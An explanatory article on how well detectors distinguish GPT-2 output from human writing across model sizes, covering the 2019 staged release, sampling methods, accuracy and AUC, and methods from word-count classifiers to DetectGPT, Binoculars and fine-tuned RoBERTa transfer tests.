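# Model size and the detection of GPT-2 text: what the staged release showed and what it means for detectors

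## GPT-2's four sizes, the staged release and how detectors are scored

GPT-2 is a language model that the AI company OpenAI announced on February 14, 2019 and released in four sizes over the next nine months. During the release, OpenAI measured how well software could tell each size's output from human writing. Detection got harder as the models grew, and detectors trained on output from the small models often failed on output from the large ones. Here, a generator is the language model that produced the text being tested, and a detector is any procedure that labels a text as human-written or machine-generated.

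### Next-token prediction and model size

Given a stretch of text, GPT-2 computes a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 of them. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced the model, write the probability of a whole text x as the product of these predictions:

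p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the tokens in order, and the bar means "given". Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of each token that actually comes next in real text. To generate text, a program draws one token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats.

A model's parameter count is the number of weights it has, which are the learned numbers in its arithmetic. It is a crude measure because it leaves out whether the weights are arranged in many thin layers or a few wide ones, but the arrangement matters little. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) covers models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary, and reports that changing a model's shape while keeping its parameter count fixed changed the prediction error by only a few percent.

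| Current name | Name in early documents | Layers | Width | Perplexity on WikiText-103 | Release (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | 117M | 12 | 768 | 37.50 | February |
| 355M | 345M | 24 | 1,024 | 26.37 | May |
| 774M | 762M | 36 | 1,280 | 22.05 | August |
| 1.5B | 1542M | 48 | 1,600 | 17.48 | November |

The two sets of names refer to the same four models, so a study of "GPT-2 117M" and a study of "GPT-2 124M" are about the same model. OpenAI explained in a note in its code repository, *gpt 2*, that its original parameter counts were wrong. The old names still appear in the 2019 paper and in the file names of OpenAI's data.

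Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 17 means, roughly, that the model is as uncertain at each word as if it were choosing among 17 equally likely words. WikiText-103 is a collection of Wikipedia articles, and the steady fall down the column shows that adding parameters improved the prediction of human text.

### The staged release

In February OpenAI released only the 124M model and code for sampling from it. It held back the three larger models, the training data and the training code. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) cites concern about "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", and lists misleading news articles, online impersonation, faked social media posts, spam and phishing as possible misuses. OpenAI knew that other groups could reproduce the work, but it hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give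 people time to discuss what such models might do.

The 355M model followed in May. OpenAI judged it riskier than the smallest model but much less risky than the largest, and thought that many others could already train something similar. It gave partners in AI and security research access to the two larger models. The 774M model came out in August, after OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. The 1.5B model came out in November with a detector for its output, and OpenAI reported seeing no strong evidence of misuse.

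*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the company's account of the process, describes using findings from smaller models to guide decisions about larger ones before those were public. For detection, the plan makes the substantial assumption that findings from small models carry over to large ones. A detector built in February on the output of the 124M model would help in November only if it also worked on the output of a model with about twelve times as many parameters.

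A dataset that OpenAI published in May let outsiders test that assumption early, because they could train a detector on one size's output and test it on another's without having either model. The dataset covered all four sizes, including the two that the public could not yet run. For each size, OpenAI supplied 250,000 training samples from the model's full probability distribution and 250,000 from a truncated one, for a total of two million machine-written training samples. Each set came with another 5,000 samples for validation and 5,000 for testing. The human texts were 250,000 documents from the held-out part of WebText, the collection of web pages on which OpenAI had trained GPT-2.

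### Three ways to draw a token

The program that draws the tokens can use a model's whole probability distribution or only part of it, so the probabilities alone don't determine the output. This choice also changes the evidence available to a detector.

In this example, a model considers just six continuations of the opening "She poured the coffee into the". The probabilities in the second column below are invented for illustration.

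| Next token | Temperature 1 | Top-k, k = 3 | Nucleus, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| mug | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| pot | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| sink | 0.10 | 0 | 0.11 |
| piano | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| whereas | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

Temperature-1 sampling draws from the model's full, unaltered distribution, so "whereas" turns up one time in 25. The temperature, t, is the number by which the program divides the model's raw scores before turning them into probabilities, so t = 1 changes nothing. A lower t favours the likely tokens. At t = 0.5, the probability of "cup" would rise from 0.40 to 0.61.

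Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. With k = 3, it keeps "cup", "mug" and "pot", whose probabilities add up to 0.80. Dividing each probability by 0.80 makes the three add up to 1. OpenAI used k = 40 in its tests.

Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen share p. With p = 0.9, it keeps four tokens here, because the first three add up to only 0.80. The program then rescales the four probabilities in the same way. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) proposed the method because no single k suits every context. After "The Eiffel Tower is in", a model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.95. Nucleus sampling at p = 0.9 would then keep only "Paris", while top-k with k = 3 would also keep two poor candidates, and rescaling would make them slightly more likely than before.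 When hundreds of words would fit equally well, a small k excludes most of them.

The reason to cut any tokens when sampling is what Holtzman and colleagues call the unreliable tail, tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together get too much of the probability. If bad candidates hold 1% of the probability at each step, a 500-token passage will contain about five of them, and each one becomes part of the context for everything after it.

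Cutting the tail also leaves traces, though. Holtzman and colleagues generated 5,000 passages per method with the 774M model and measured how probable they were under that model. Text sampled from the full distribution was less probable than human text, and top-k text was more probable. A detector can exploit either deviation, but a rule tuned to one may misclassify text with the other. Comparisons between model sizes therefore have to hold the sampling method fixed. OpenAI's May dataset covers temperature-1 and top-k sampling, and its November tests added nucleus sampling, with p varying between 0.8 and 1.0.

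### How to score a detector

Most detectors give each text a score, with higher scores for text that looks more machine-like, and a threshold turns the score into a label. Accuracy is the share of labels that are correct. Solaiman and colleagues ran each November test on 5,000 WebText documents and 5,000 generated samples. On an evenly split set, guessing scores 50%, and so does a detector that labels everything as human. With 10,000 texts, the standard error of the accuracy is at most half a percentage point, so differences of several points between model sizes are very unlikely to be due to which texts were sampled.

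Accuracy combines two kinds of error, missing machine text and wrongly flagging human text. A detector that catches 90% of machine texts and wrongly flags 10% of human ones scores 90% on a balanced set, and so does one that catches 80% and never flags a human text. A teacher who has to act on the result would much prefer the second. The false positive rate, the share of human texts wrongly labelled as machine-generated, is 10% for the first detector and zero for the second. *AEyeDE* (2026) argues that false accusations are unacceptable in academic or forensic settings, and that a usable detector must catch most machine text while flagging very little human text. *MGTEVAL* (2026), a platform for comparing detectors, reports the share of machine texts caught at false positive rates of 1% and 0.1%.

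In August 2019, OpenAI wrote that a deployed detection system would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. Its own research at the time put existing methods in the low to mid 90s. A detector that is right 95% of the time on both human and machine text will wrongly flag 500 of every 10,000 human texts.

Later studies often report the AUC (area under the curve) instead, which is the chance that a detector scores a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human text. Suppose three machine texts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three human texts score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The machine text scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a lower value means that the detector tends to score human texts as more machine-like than machine texts, as *When Personalization Tricks Detectors* (2025) points out.

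The AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes it useful for comparing detectors but less informative about how one would perform in use. *DetectAnyLLM* (2025) makes this objection and also reports the share of machine texts caught at a 5% false positive rate. An accuracy of 95% and an AUC of 0.95 measure different things, so comparing OpenAI's 2019 accuracies with the AUCs of later papers can mislead.

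### Two claims about size

OpenAI's results support two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that larger models' text is harder to detect, even for a detector trained on it. This claim concerns matched detection, which means testing a detector on the same generator and sampling method it was trained on. In matched tests, the accuracy of OpenAI's simplest detector, which relied on word counts, fell from 88% on the 124M model to 74% on the 1.5B model. The second claim is that detectors trained on small models fail on large ones. This claim concerns transfer, which means testing a detector on a generator or sampling method it was not trained on.

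Solaiman and colleagues report that training a detector on smaller models' output hurts its performance on larger models' output, and in the next sentence conclude that larger models' output will become harder to detect. The conclusion may be right, but failed transfer is weak evidence for it, because a detector can fail on unfamiliar text that would have been easy to catch with the right training examples.

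Some arithmetic separates the two effects. Write A(small, large) for the accuracy of a detector trained on the small model's output and tested on the large model's. Then:

A(small, small) − A(small, large) = [A(small, small) − A(large, large)] + [A(large, large) − A(small, large)]

The left side is the total drop in accuracy that a user would notice when the generator changes. The first bracket is the part that remains when each detector has the right training data. The second bracket is the accuracy gap, the part caused by training on the wrong model. With invented figures, suppose a detector trained on the small model scores 99% on that model and 60% on the large one, while a detector trained on the large model scores 97% on the large model. The total drop is 39 points, of which 2 come from the first bracket and 37 are the accuracy gap.

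The two problems have different remedies. New samples from the large model can close an accuracy gap if someone can get them, so it mattered that OpenAI published output from models it was still withholding. More samples do much less about a fall in matched accuracy, which requires a better detector or longer texts. If the large model's output is in fact closer to human writing, there is a limit to what any detector can do. Even matched accuracy is only a lower bound on what is possible, because a stronger detector may find differences that word counts miss.

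A collapse in transfer accuracy can also overstate how much worse the detector has become at telling machine text from human text. If the large model's texts score somewhat lower than the small model's, they may fall below the old threshold and push accuracy towards 50%, while still scoring higher than most human texts. The AUC would then stay high, and lowering the threshold would recover much of the lost accuracy.

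The GPT-2 family suits this kind of analysis unusually well because all four models were trained on the same data. That dataset, WebText, held about 8 million documents, or 40 GB of text, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and that had received at least 3 "karma", the site's measure of approval. Radford and colleagues also gave the models the same vocabulary and basic design. In most comparisons between language models, the training data changes along with the size, and a change in data alone can make a detector less accurate. Solaiman and colleagues cite work at Facebook AI Research in which detectors transferred well between similar-sized models trained on similar data and much worse when the data differed. Training data can't explain differences in detection between the GPT-2 models. Besides size, the main known difference between them is the learning rate, the size of the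 adjustments during training, which Radford and colleagues tuned by hand for each model.

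## Simple detectors: word counts and probability thresholds

When OpenAI published its dataset of GPT-2 output in May 2019, it also reported results for two simple detectors. One learns from word counts in labelled examples, and OpenAI released its code for other researchers to improve on. The other measures how probable a text is under a language model and needs no labelled examples. Clark, Radford and Wu of OpenAI described both in a short note that covers all four model sizes.

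### Counting words and word pairs

The word-count detector turns each text into a long list of numbers, one for every word and every pair of neighbouring words in its vocabulary. Each number is a TF-IDF value (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which combines how often a term occurs in the text with how rare it is elsewhere. In its simplest form:

TF-IDF = (occurrences in the text) × ln(N / n)

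N is the number of documents in the collection, and n is the number that contain the term. A word that occurs in every document has a weight of ln(1) = 0 and so has no effect, while a rare surname gets a large weight.

Logistic regression then multiplies each value by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum z into a probability that the text is machine-generated, 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). A positive weight raises this probability. The example below uses the sentence "He said he would call Lopez" and a collection of 1,000 documents, with invented document counts and weights. To keep the sum short, all other words and pairs have a weight of zero.

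| Term | Documents with the term | ln(N / n) | Occurrences | TF-IDF | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| he | 500 | 0.69 | 2 | 1.39 | +1.0 | +1.39 |
| he said | 200 | 1.61 | 1 | 1.61 | +0.5 | +0.80 |
| Lopez | 5 | 5.30 | 1 | 5.30 | −0.6 | −3.18 |

The contributions add up to −0.99, which gives a probability of 27%, so the detector labels the sentence as human. Replacing "Lopez" with "her", which occurs in 250 of the documents and has a weight of +0.8, changes the last contribution to +1.11. The sum then rises to 3.30 and the probability to 96%.

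During training, the program goes through labelled texts and adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the correct labels. The method is not specific to GPT-2. It uses only the counts of words and word pairs, so a story that contradicts itself in every paragraph gets the same score as a coherent one with the same counts.

Clark and colleagues report these accuracies in matched tests:

| Generator | Temperature 1 | Top-k, k = 40 |
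|---|---|---|
| 124M | 88.29% | 96.79% |
| 355M | 88.94% | 95.22% |
| 774M | 77.16% | 94.43% |
| 1.5B | 74.31% | 92.69% |

In the temperature-1 column, accuracy falls unevenly as the models get larger. It is slightly higher on the 355M model than on the 124M model, although with 10,000 test texts a difference of 0.65 points could easily be chance. It then drops by almost 12 points from 355M to 774M, but by only 3 more when the parameter count doubles again to 1.5B, leaving it 14 points lower on the largest model than on the smallest. Text from the two larger models is therefore harder to detect this way than text from the two smaller ones, but these four numbers are weak evidence for a rule about how much accuracy falls with each doubling.

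The top-k column does fall at every step, by 4 points in all, compared with 14 at temperature 1. But the share of texts that the detector mislabels more than doubles in both cases, from 11.7% to 25.7% at temperature 1 and from 3.2% to 7.3% with top-k sampling.

Top-k text is easier to detect at every model size, by 6 to 18 points, because cutting off the unlikely tokens changes the mix of words. For example, Clark and colleagues found that top-k text has too few proper nouns and too many pronouns. Any particular surname is usually an improbable next word, so it often falls outside the top 40, whereas "he" or "it" fits almost anywhere. A detector that counts words should be able to pick up this difference, as the Lopez example suggests.

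Word-count detectors are still around. In *TF-IDF Logistic Regression AI-Text Detector*, the developer rasbt reports 98.17% accuracy for one trained on human and AI text. That figure comes from cross-validation, which means training on part of a dataset and testing on the rest, so it is a matched result like those in the table. The developer warns that performance may change on generators, domains and languages missing from the training data.

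### Thresholding the probability of a text

The other 2019 detector uses an existing language model as a scoring model, or scorer. The scorer gives the probability of each token in the text. The detector adds up the logarithms of these probabilities to get log p(x), the log probability of the whole text, and compares it with a threshold. This detector is zero-shot, meaning that it does not train on labelled examples. Someone still has to choose the threshold and, less obviously, decide which side of it counts as machine-generated.

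The right side depends on how the generator draws its tokens. In the coffee example from the previous section, suppose human writers use the two odd words, "piano" and "whereas", less often than the model predicts. The last column below shows the average log probability of the next token, always calculated from the model's unaltered probabilities.

| Who picks the token | cup | mug | pot | sink | piano | whereas | Average log probability |
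|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, top-k with k = 3 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.25 |
| Human writers (invented) | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.01 | −1.42 |
| Model, temperature 1 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 | −1.53 |

Human text is less probable than top-k samples and more probable than temperature-1 samples, because top-k sampling never picks improbable tokens and temperature-1 sampling picks them a little too often. Clark and colleagues found the same ordering in their tests, as did Holtzman and colleagues. A detector that flags high-probability text will therefore catch top-k samples and pass temperature-1 samples as human. Someone who does not know the sampling method would need two thresholds, one for text that is too probable and one for text that is too improbable.

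When the sampling method was known, GPT-2 detected its own top-k output 81.8% of the time, and the rate barely varied with model size. Solaiman and colleagues later put the figure for the 1.5B model at 83% to 85%. Both figures are well below the 92.69% that word counts reach on the same kind of text. Model size did matter at temperature 1, where detection rates fell as the generators improved and larger scorers did better than smaller ones.

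Clark and colleagues also used models of one size to score the output of another. With top-k sampling, the 124M model detected the 1.5B model's output as well as the 1.5B model did, but the 1.5B model was poor at detecting the 124M model's output. This was surprising because the 1.5B model is the better language model. No one examined the pattern systematically until four years later.

### A GPT-2 fine-tuned on Amazon reviews

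OpenAI also tested both detectors on a generator that neither had been set up for, a version of the 1.5B model fine-tuned on Amazon reviews. Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a narrower collection of text, and anyone with a copy of a released model can do it. The starting value in the last row is calculated from the reported drop of 13 points.

| Detector | Sampling | Original 1.5B model | Fine-tuned on reviews |
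|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | Top-k | 92.7% | 70.2% |
| Probability threshold | Top-k | 81.8% | 76.2% |
| Probability threshold | Temperature 1 | about 76% | 63.2% |

The word-count detector lost 22.5 points on top-k text. Clark and colleagues attribute about half of that to length, since reviews are shorter than web pages and shorter texts are harder to classify. The probability threshold lost less than 6 points and outperformed the word-count detector. The weights that the word-count detector learned from web pages may be wrong for product reviews, a problem the threshold avoids because it has no such weights.

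This test measures only transfer, because OpenAI did not also train a word-count detector on the fine-tuned model's reviews. Doing so would have shown how much of the drop in accuracy came from the text being harder to detect and how much from training the detector on the wrong data. The transfer test does support OpenAI's more modest conclusion that fine-tuning a released model can help someone evade a fixed detector.

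The last row also shows that the threshold is not always the weaker method. On temperature-1 text from the original 1.5B model, it scored about 76%, slightly better than the 74.3% for word counts. It did clearly worse on top-k text.

### DetectGPT's comparison with reworded copies

A fixed threshold has trouble with subject matter. A routine weather report is probable whoever wrote it, and a surreal poem is improbable whoever wrote it. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, dealt with this by comparing each text with slightly altered copies of itself. The procedure has five steps:

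1. Blank out random two-word spans until 15% of the words are gone.
2. Fill the blanks with T5, a language model trained to complete gaps in text. The result is a lightly reworded copy.
3. Repeat until there are about 100 copies.
4. Compute the log probability of the original and of every copy under the scorer.
5. Subtract the copies' average from the original's value, divide by the copies' standard deviation, and flag the text if the result exceeds a threshold.

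Suppose a machine-written text on an unusual subject has a log probability of −360, and its copies average −372 with a standard deviation of 4. Its DetectGPT score is 12 / 4 = 3. A human-written text on a routine subject has a log probability of −300, and its copies average −301 with the same standard deviation, so its score is 0.25. DetectGPT correctly ranks the machine text as more machine-like, while a plain probability threshold would rank the human text that way because −300 is higher than −360.

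The underlying hypothesis is that a model's own phrasing is close to a local peak of its probability function, so that most small changes make the text less probable. Human phrasing has no special relation to that function, and a change may move the probability either way. Mitchell and colleagues connect this to curvature. For a function f of one variable, the second derivative is roughly

f″(x) ≈ f(x + 1) + f(x − 1) − 2f(x)

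and it is negative when the two neighbours are on average lower than the point between them, as at the top of a hill. With many variables, averaging over random steps z gives

f(x) − average of f(x + z) ≈ −½ tr(H)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives and tr(H) is the sum of its diagonal, a measure of total curvature. With f as the log probability, the left side is DetectGPT's score before the division. Words do not vary continuously, so the derivation treats each rewording as a small step in a space of meanings. That makes it more of an interpretation than a proof, but one experiment fits it well. Replacing words at random worked poorly, and larger versions of T5, which produce more natural rewordings, worked better.

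Mitchell and colleagues tested the method on news articles, Wikipedia paragraphs and stories from Reddit. Each generator continued the first 30 tokens of a human text. On news written by the 1.5B GPT-2, the method reached an AUC of 0.99, compared with 0.86 for a plain probability threshold. On news from GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters, it reached 0.95, compared with 0.77 for the threshold. The method also worked on partly edited text, with an AUC on news that stayed above 0.8 when nearly a quarter of the machine text was replaced.

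DetectGPT is slow, though, because it must produce and score about 100 copies of every text. Mitchell and colleagues also tried all nine pairings of three models and found that accuracy dropped when the model scoring the text was not the one that generated it. A teacher with a suspicious essay rarely knows which model might have written it, and may have no access to that model's probabilities. In the same tests, GPT-2 and the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo seemed to be better scorers than GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters.

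### Why small models make good scorers

Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues followed up on that hint in *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2023), which paired 23 scorers, ranging from 70 million to 6.7 billion parameters, with 15 generators. For each pairing, they applied the curvature test to 300 human texts and 300 machine texts. The published version, *Smaller Language Models are Better Zero-shot Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2024), adds GPT-4 as a generator.

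The best all-round scorers were among the smallest models. OPT-125M, from a family of open models made by Meta, had an average AUC of 0.92 across all the generators. OPT-6.7B, from the same family, has more than 50 times as many parameters but averaged 0.54, hardly better than guessing. On GPT-4's text, their AUCs were 0.90 and 0.71.

The experiment included all four sizes of GPT-2 as both scorers and generators, and those sixteen AUCs bear directly on the puzzle from 2019:

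| Generator | Scorer 124M | Scorer 355M | Scorer 774M | Scorer 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| 355M | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| 774M | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| 1.5B | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

On the diagonal, where each model scores its own output, the AUC falls only from 1.00 to 0.98 as the models grow. The large differences are in the top row, where the 1.5B model barely separates the 124M model's text from human text. The 124M model detects text from every model size well. For this kind of detector, the main risk is therefore in using a large model to score a small model's text. The small model released in February 2019 would have worked well for detecting text from the model released that November.

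Mireshghallah and colleagues examined the scores to find out why. A large scorer predicts human writing well, so it gives that writing a high probability. Text from a much smaller model contains word choices that the large scorer rates as unlikely, which lowers its score to the level of human text or below. With OPT-6.7B as the scorer and DistilGPT-2, a compressed version of GPT-2, as the generator, the AUC was 0.15, meaning that the method usually ranked human text as more machine-like than the generated text. A small scorer is worse at predicting human writing but gives high scores to the output of models its own size and larger, so its scores for human and machine text differ for nearly every generator.

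If this explanation is right, how well a scorer detects generated text depends on how closely it fits human text, and parameter count matters only because larger models usually fit it better. Experiments with Pythia, a family of models released with copies saved at various points in training, support this explanation. At each of the three sizes examined, the fully trained copy was the worst detector and a partly trained copy was the best, although all copies of that size had the same number of parameters.

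The advice to use a small scorer has limits. Ten of the sixteen generators had 1.5 billion parameters or fewer, and large scorers do worst on text from those generators, so the averages exaggerate the advantage of small scorers for detecting text from large generators. The advantage also depends on the test. With a plain log-probability threshold instead of curvature, all four OPT scorers had AUCs of 0.94 or 0.95 on text from ChatGPT and GPT-4, so scorer size made almost no difference. The older threshold method also did better than the curvature test on this text.

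### Fast-DetectGPT

Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, removed the rewriting step. When a scorer reads a text, it computes a probability for every possible token at every position, so the alternatives to each actual token are already there. Fast-DetectGPT compares the log probability of the actual tokens with what the alternatives would give on average:

d(x) = (log p(x) − μ) / σ

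Here μ is the expected log probability if each token were drawn from the model's predictions, with the preceding text unchanged, and σ is the standard deviation of that log probability. In the coffee example, μ is −1.53 and σ is 0.67. The actual word "cup", with a log probability of −0.92, scores +0.91, and "piano", at −2.81, scores −1.92. Over a whole text, the differences from μ and the variances are each summed. If the same model supplies both the alternatives and the scores, −μ is the model's entropy, its average uncertainty about the next token, and the numerator is log probability plus entropy. Both quantities had been used as weak detectors for years, and Bao and colleagues were surprised at how well the sum worked.

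The scorer runs once instead of about a hundred times. On a test with five generators, the running time fell from about 22 hours to 4 minutes, and accuracy improved. The AUCs below are averages over news, Wikipedia paragraphs and stories. Each generator scores its own text in the first three rows, and GPT-Neo scores all the text in the last two.

| Method | GPT-2 (1.5B) | OPT (2.7B) | GPT-Neo (2.7B) | GPT-J (6B) | GPT-NeoX (20B) |
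|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability threshold | 0.913 | 0.896 | 0.890 | 0.848 | 0.795 |
| DetectGPT | 0.992 | 0.976 | 0.980 | 0.935 | 0.894 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.997 | 0.991 | 0.994 | 0.987 | 0.975 |
| DetectGPT, GPT-Neo scoring | 0.852 | 0.839 | 0.980 | 0.858 | 0.840 |
| Fast-DetectGPT, GPT-Neo scoring | 0.983 | 0.957 | 0.998 | 0.959 | 0.940 |

In the first three rows, detection gets harder from GPT-Neo to GPT-J to GPT-NeoX, three models that the research group EleutherAI trained on the same collection of text. The drop is 0.095 for the plain 2019 threshold and 0.019 for Fast-DetectGPT, so a good part of the threshold's drop comes from its own weakness rather than from a property of larger models' text.

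Bao and colleagues report scores of around 3 for machine text and around zero for human text. Under the formula, however, text that the scorer itself generates at temperature 1 should also score about zero on average, because μ is the average log probability of tokens drawn from the scorer's full distribution. Truncated sampling would produce scores like those reported for machine text. In the coffee example, top-k sampling exceeds the expected log probability by 0.28 per token, which gives a score of about 4 over 100 such tokens.

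The DetectGPT results are similarly puzzling. Mitchell and colleagues describe their main samples as temperature-1 output, yet their simple probability threshold classifies high-probability text as machine-written, the reverse of what OpenAI found for such text. The choice of human texts may explain some of this, because OpenAI compared GPT-2's output with the kind of web pages GPT-2 was trained on. The sampling software may also have dropped unlikely tokens by default. It seems safest to compare these AUCs with OpenAI's top-k results and not to assume that they hold for text sampled from the full distribution.

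With substitute scorers, Fast-DetectGPT reached an average AUC of 0.96 on ChatGPT's text and 0.91 on GPT-4's. On stories, it caught 87% of ChatGPT's output at a false positive rate of 1%, but catching 89% of GPT-4's required a false positive rate of nearly 10%. In the same comparison, DetectGPT scored much lower, at 0.82 on ChatGPT and 0.62 on GPT-4, and even the plain threshold did better, at 0.94 and 0.82. The ranking of simple methods on the open models did not hold for the chatbots. *Glimpse* (2024) later extended Fast-DetectGPT to proprietary scorers, which do not provide their full distributions, by estimating the missing probabilities.

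### Binoculars

*Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) starts from a problem that prompts cause for probability thresholds. When asked for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, GPT-4 wrote about "Dr. Capy Cosmos" and his research on black holes. The text is unsurprising given the request, but a detector has only the answer. Without the prompt, the combination of "capybara" and "astrophysics" is very improbable, so a plain threshold classifies the text as human writing.

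Binoculars corrects for this with two closely related models, Falcon-7B and a version of it trained to follow instructions, Falcon-7B-Instruct. The score is a ratio:

B = (surprise at the actual tokens) / (surprise at the tokens Falcon-7B predicts)

Surprise is the average negative log probability under Falcon-7B-Instruct. The numerator is the surprise of the text itself, which equals its log perplexity. The denominator is the expected surprise if the token at each position were drawn from Falcon-7B's probabilities. An unusual subject raises both, so most of its effect cancels. A text with a ratio below 0.901 counts as machine-generated. The capybara text has a log perplexity of 2.20, above the average for human writing, but its ratio is 0.73.

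Fast-DetectGPT makes much the same correction by subtraction, since it also compares the actual tokens with a model's predictions at each point. Hans and colleagues found that using one Falcon model for both parts of the ratio still worked, but using two models worked better.

The gain is clearest at very low false positive rates. On news articles by ChatGPT, Falcon's perplexity alone had a near-perfect AUC of 0.99, but with the threshold set to flag only one human text in 10,000, it caught 65% of the machine texts, while Binoculars caught 95%. Across news, stories and student essays, Binoculars caught more than 90% at the same false positive rate, without training on ChatGPT's output.

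The ratio measures predictability, which is only indirect evidence of authorship. The US Constitution scores 0.76, well inside the machine range, because it appears so often in training data that language models can reproduce it almost word for word. Random strings of tokens score as human. The fixed threshold can also fail when the generator changes. Binoculars missed about 10% of the GPT-4 texts in an existing collection, but it missed 58% of the 129 new texts that Hans and colleagues generated from prompts in that collection, using the GPT-4 available in March 2024. In the same test with Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, it missed 3%.

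## Fine-tuned classifiers and transfer between model sizes

OpenAI made the detector it released with the 1.5B model in November 2019 by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a language model from Facebook AI, on labelled examples of human and GPT-2 text. This detector can use word order, which word counts discard, and it doesn't reduce a whole text to one number as a probability threshold does. Solaiman and colleagues also fine-tuned RoBERTa to measure how well a detector trained on text from one GPT-2 size works on text from another.

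### How RoBERTa becomes a detector

RoBERTa is a retrained version of Google's BERT, and both models learned by filling in blanks. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) describe how the training program selects 15% of the tokens in a passage at random. It replaces most of them with a blank and a few with random tokens, leaves the rest of the selected tokens unchanged, and trains the model to predict the originals. The model can use the text on both sides of a blank. In "She poured the ___ into the cup", the word "cup" helps the model predict "coffee". GPT-2 would have to predict "coffee" from "She poured the" alone.

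A model that fills in blanks does not yet label texts, which is why the fine-tuning is necessary. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, keeps a copy of OpenAI's training script. The script adds a small output layer that gives each text two scores, h for "human" and m for "machine", which convert into a probability:

p(machine) = eᵐ / (eʰ + eᵐ)

With h = 1.2 and m = 3.4, the probability that GPT-2 wrote the text is 90%. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, so it is 0.11 if GPT-2 wrote the text and 2.30 if a person did. The script adjusts the weights after each batch of 24 training texts to lower the penalty. It changes all of RoBERTa's weights as well as those of the new layer, in very small steps. After each pass through the training texts, it measures accuracy on separate validation texts and saves the best version so far.

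Fine-tuning can use any pattern that separates the human examples from the machine examples, without anyone specifying which features should count. This makes it much more powerful than word counts. However, some of those patterns may occur only with one generator or sampling method, and then the detector will fail on text produced with others.

### The 12-by-12 test

For the transfer test, Solaiman and colleagues trained twelve detectors, one for each combination of the four GPT-2 sizes and the three sampling methods. All twelve started from the larger version of RoBERTa, which has 356 million parameters. Each detector then classified new text from all twelve combinations, which gave 144 accuracies. Twelve of these are for detectors tested on the same combination they were trained on, and the other 132 measure transfer. Every accuracy comes from 5,000 human and 5,000 machine texts of 510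 tokens, about the most that RoBERTa can process at once.

The human texts came from WebText, and RoBERTa may have been pretrained on some of the human test documents, although without labels. Its pretraining data included OpenWebText, an open recreation of WebText that may contain some pages OpenAI had held out from GPT-2. If this overlap raised the accuracies, it should have done so for all four generator sizes, so it is a bigger problem for the absolute figures than for comparisons between sizes.

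Nucleus samples were the hardest to classify. The table gives the sixteen accuracies, in percent, for detectors that OpenAI both trained and tested on such samples:

| Trained on | Tested on 124M | Tested on 355M | Tested on 774M | Tested on 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | 99.3 | 96.6 | 90.9 | 79.3 |
| 355M | 99.0 | 98.5 | 96.9 | 91.8 |
| 774M | 98.4 | 97.9 | 97.9 | 95.7 |
| 1.5B | 96.9 | 96.7 | 96.6 | 96.0 |

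If a user had trained a detector on the February model and kept it until November, its accuracy would have fallen by 20 points, from 99.3% to 79.3% (top row).

Nearly all of the detector's extra errors on the 1.5B model must be machine texts that it labelled as human. OpenAI's *gpt-2-output-dataset* has a single human test set of 5,000 documents, so a given detector makes the same mistakes on human text whichever model wrote the machine text. The detector's 99.3% accuracy on the 124M model means that it mislabelled at most 1.4% of the human texts. Its 79.3% accuracy on the 1.5B model therefore means that it caught only 59% to 60% of that model's texts, after catching almost all of the 124M model's.

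### Harder text or the wrong training data

A detector trained on the 1.5B model's own output scores 96.0% on it. This is the figure needed to split the 20-point drop into the two parts described earlier:

99.3 − 79.3 = (99.3 − 96.0) + (96.0 − 79.3) = 3.3 + 16.7

Only 3.3 points remain when each detector has the right training data. The other 16.7 points, five-sixths of the total, are the accuracy gap. The same calculation works for any pair of sizes:

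| Trained on | Tested on | Total drop | Harder text | Wrong training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | 355M | 2.7 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| 124M | 774M | 8.4 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| 124M | 1.5B | 20.0 | 3.3 | 16.7 |
| 355M | 1.5B | 6.7 | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| 774M | 1.5B | 2.2 | 1.9 | 0.3 |

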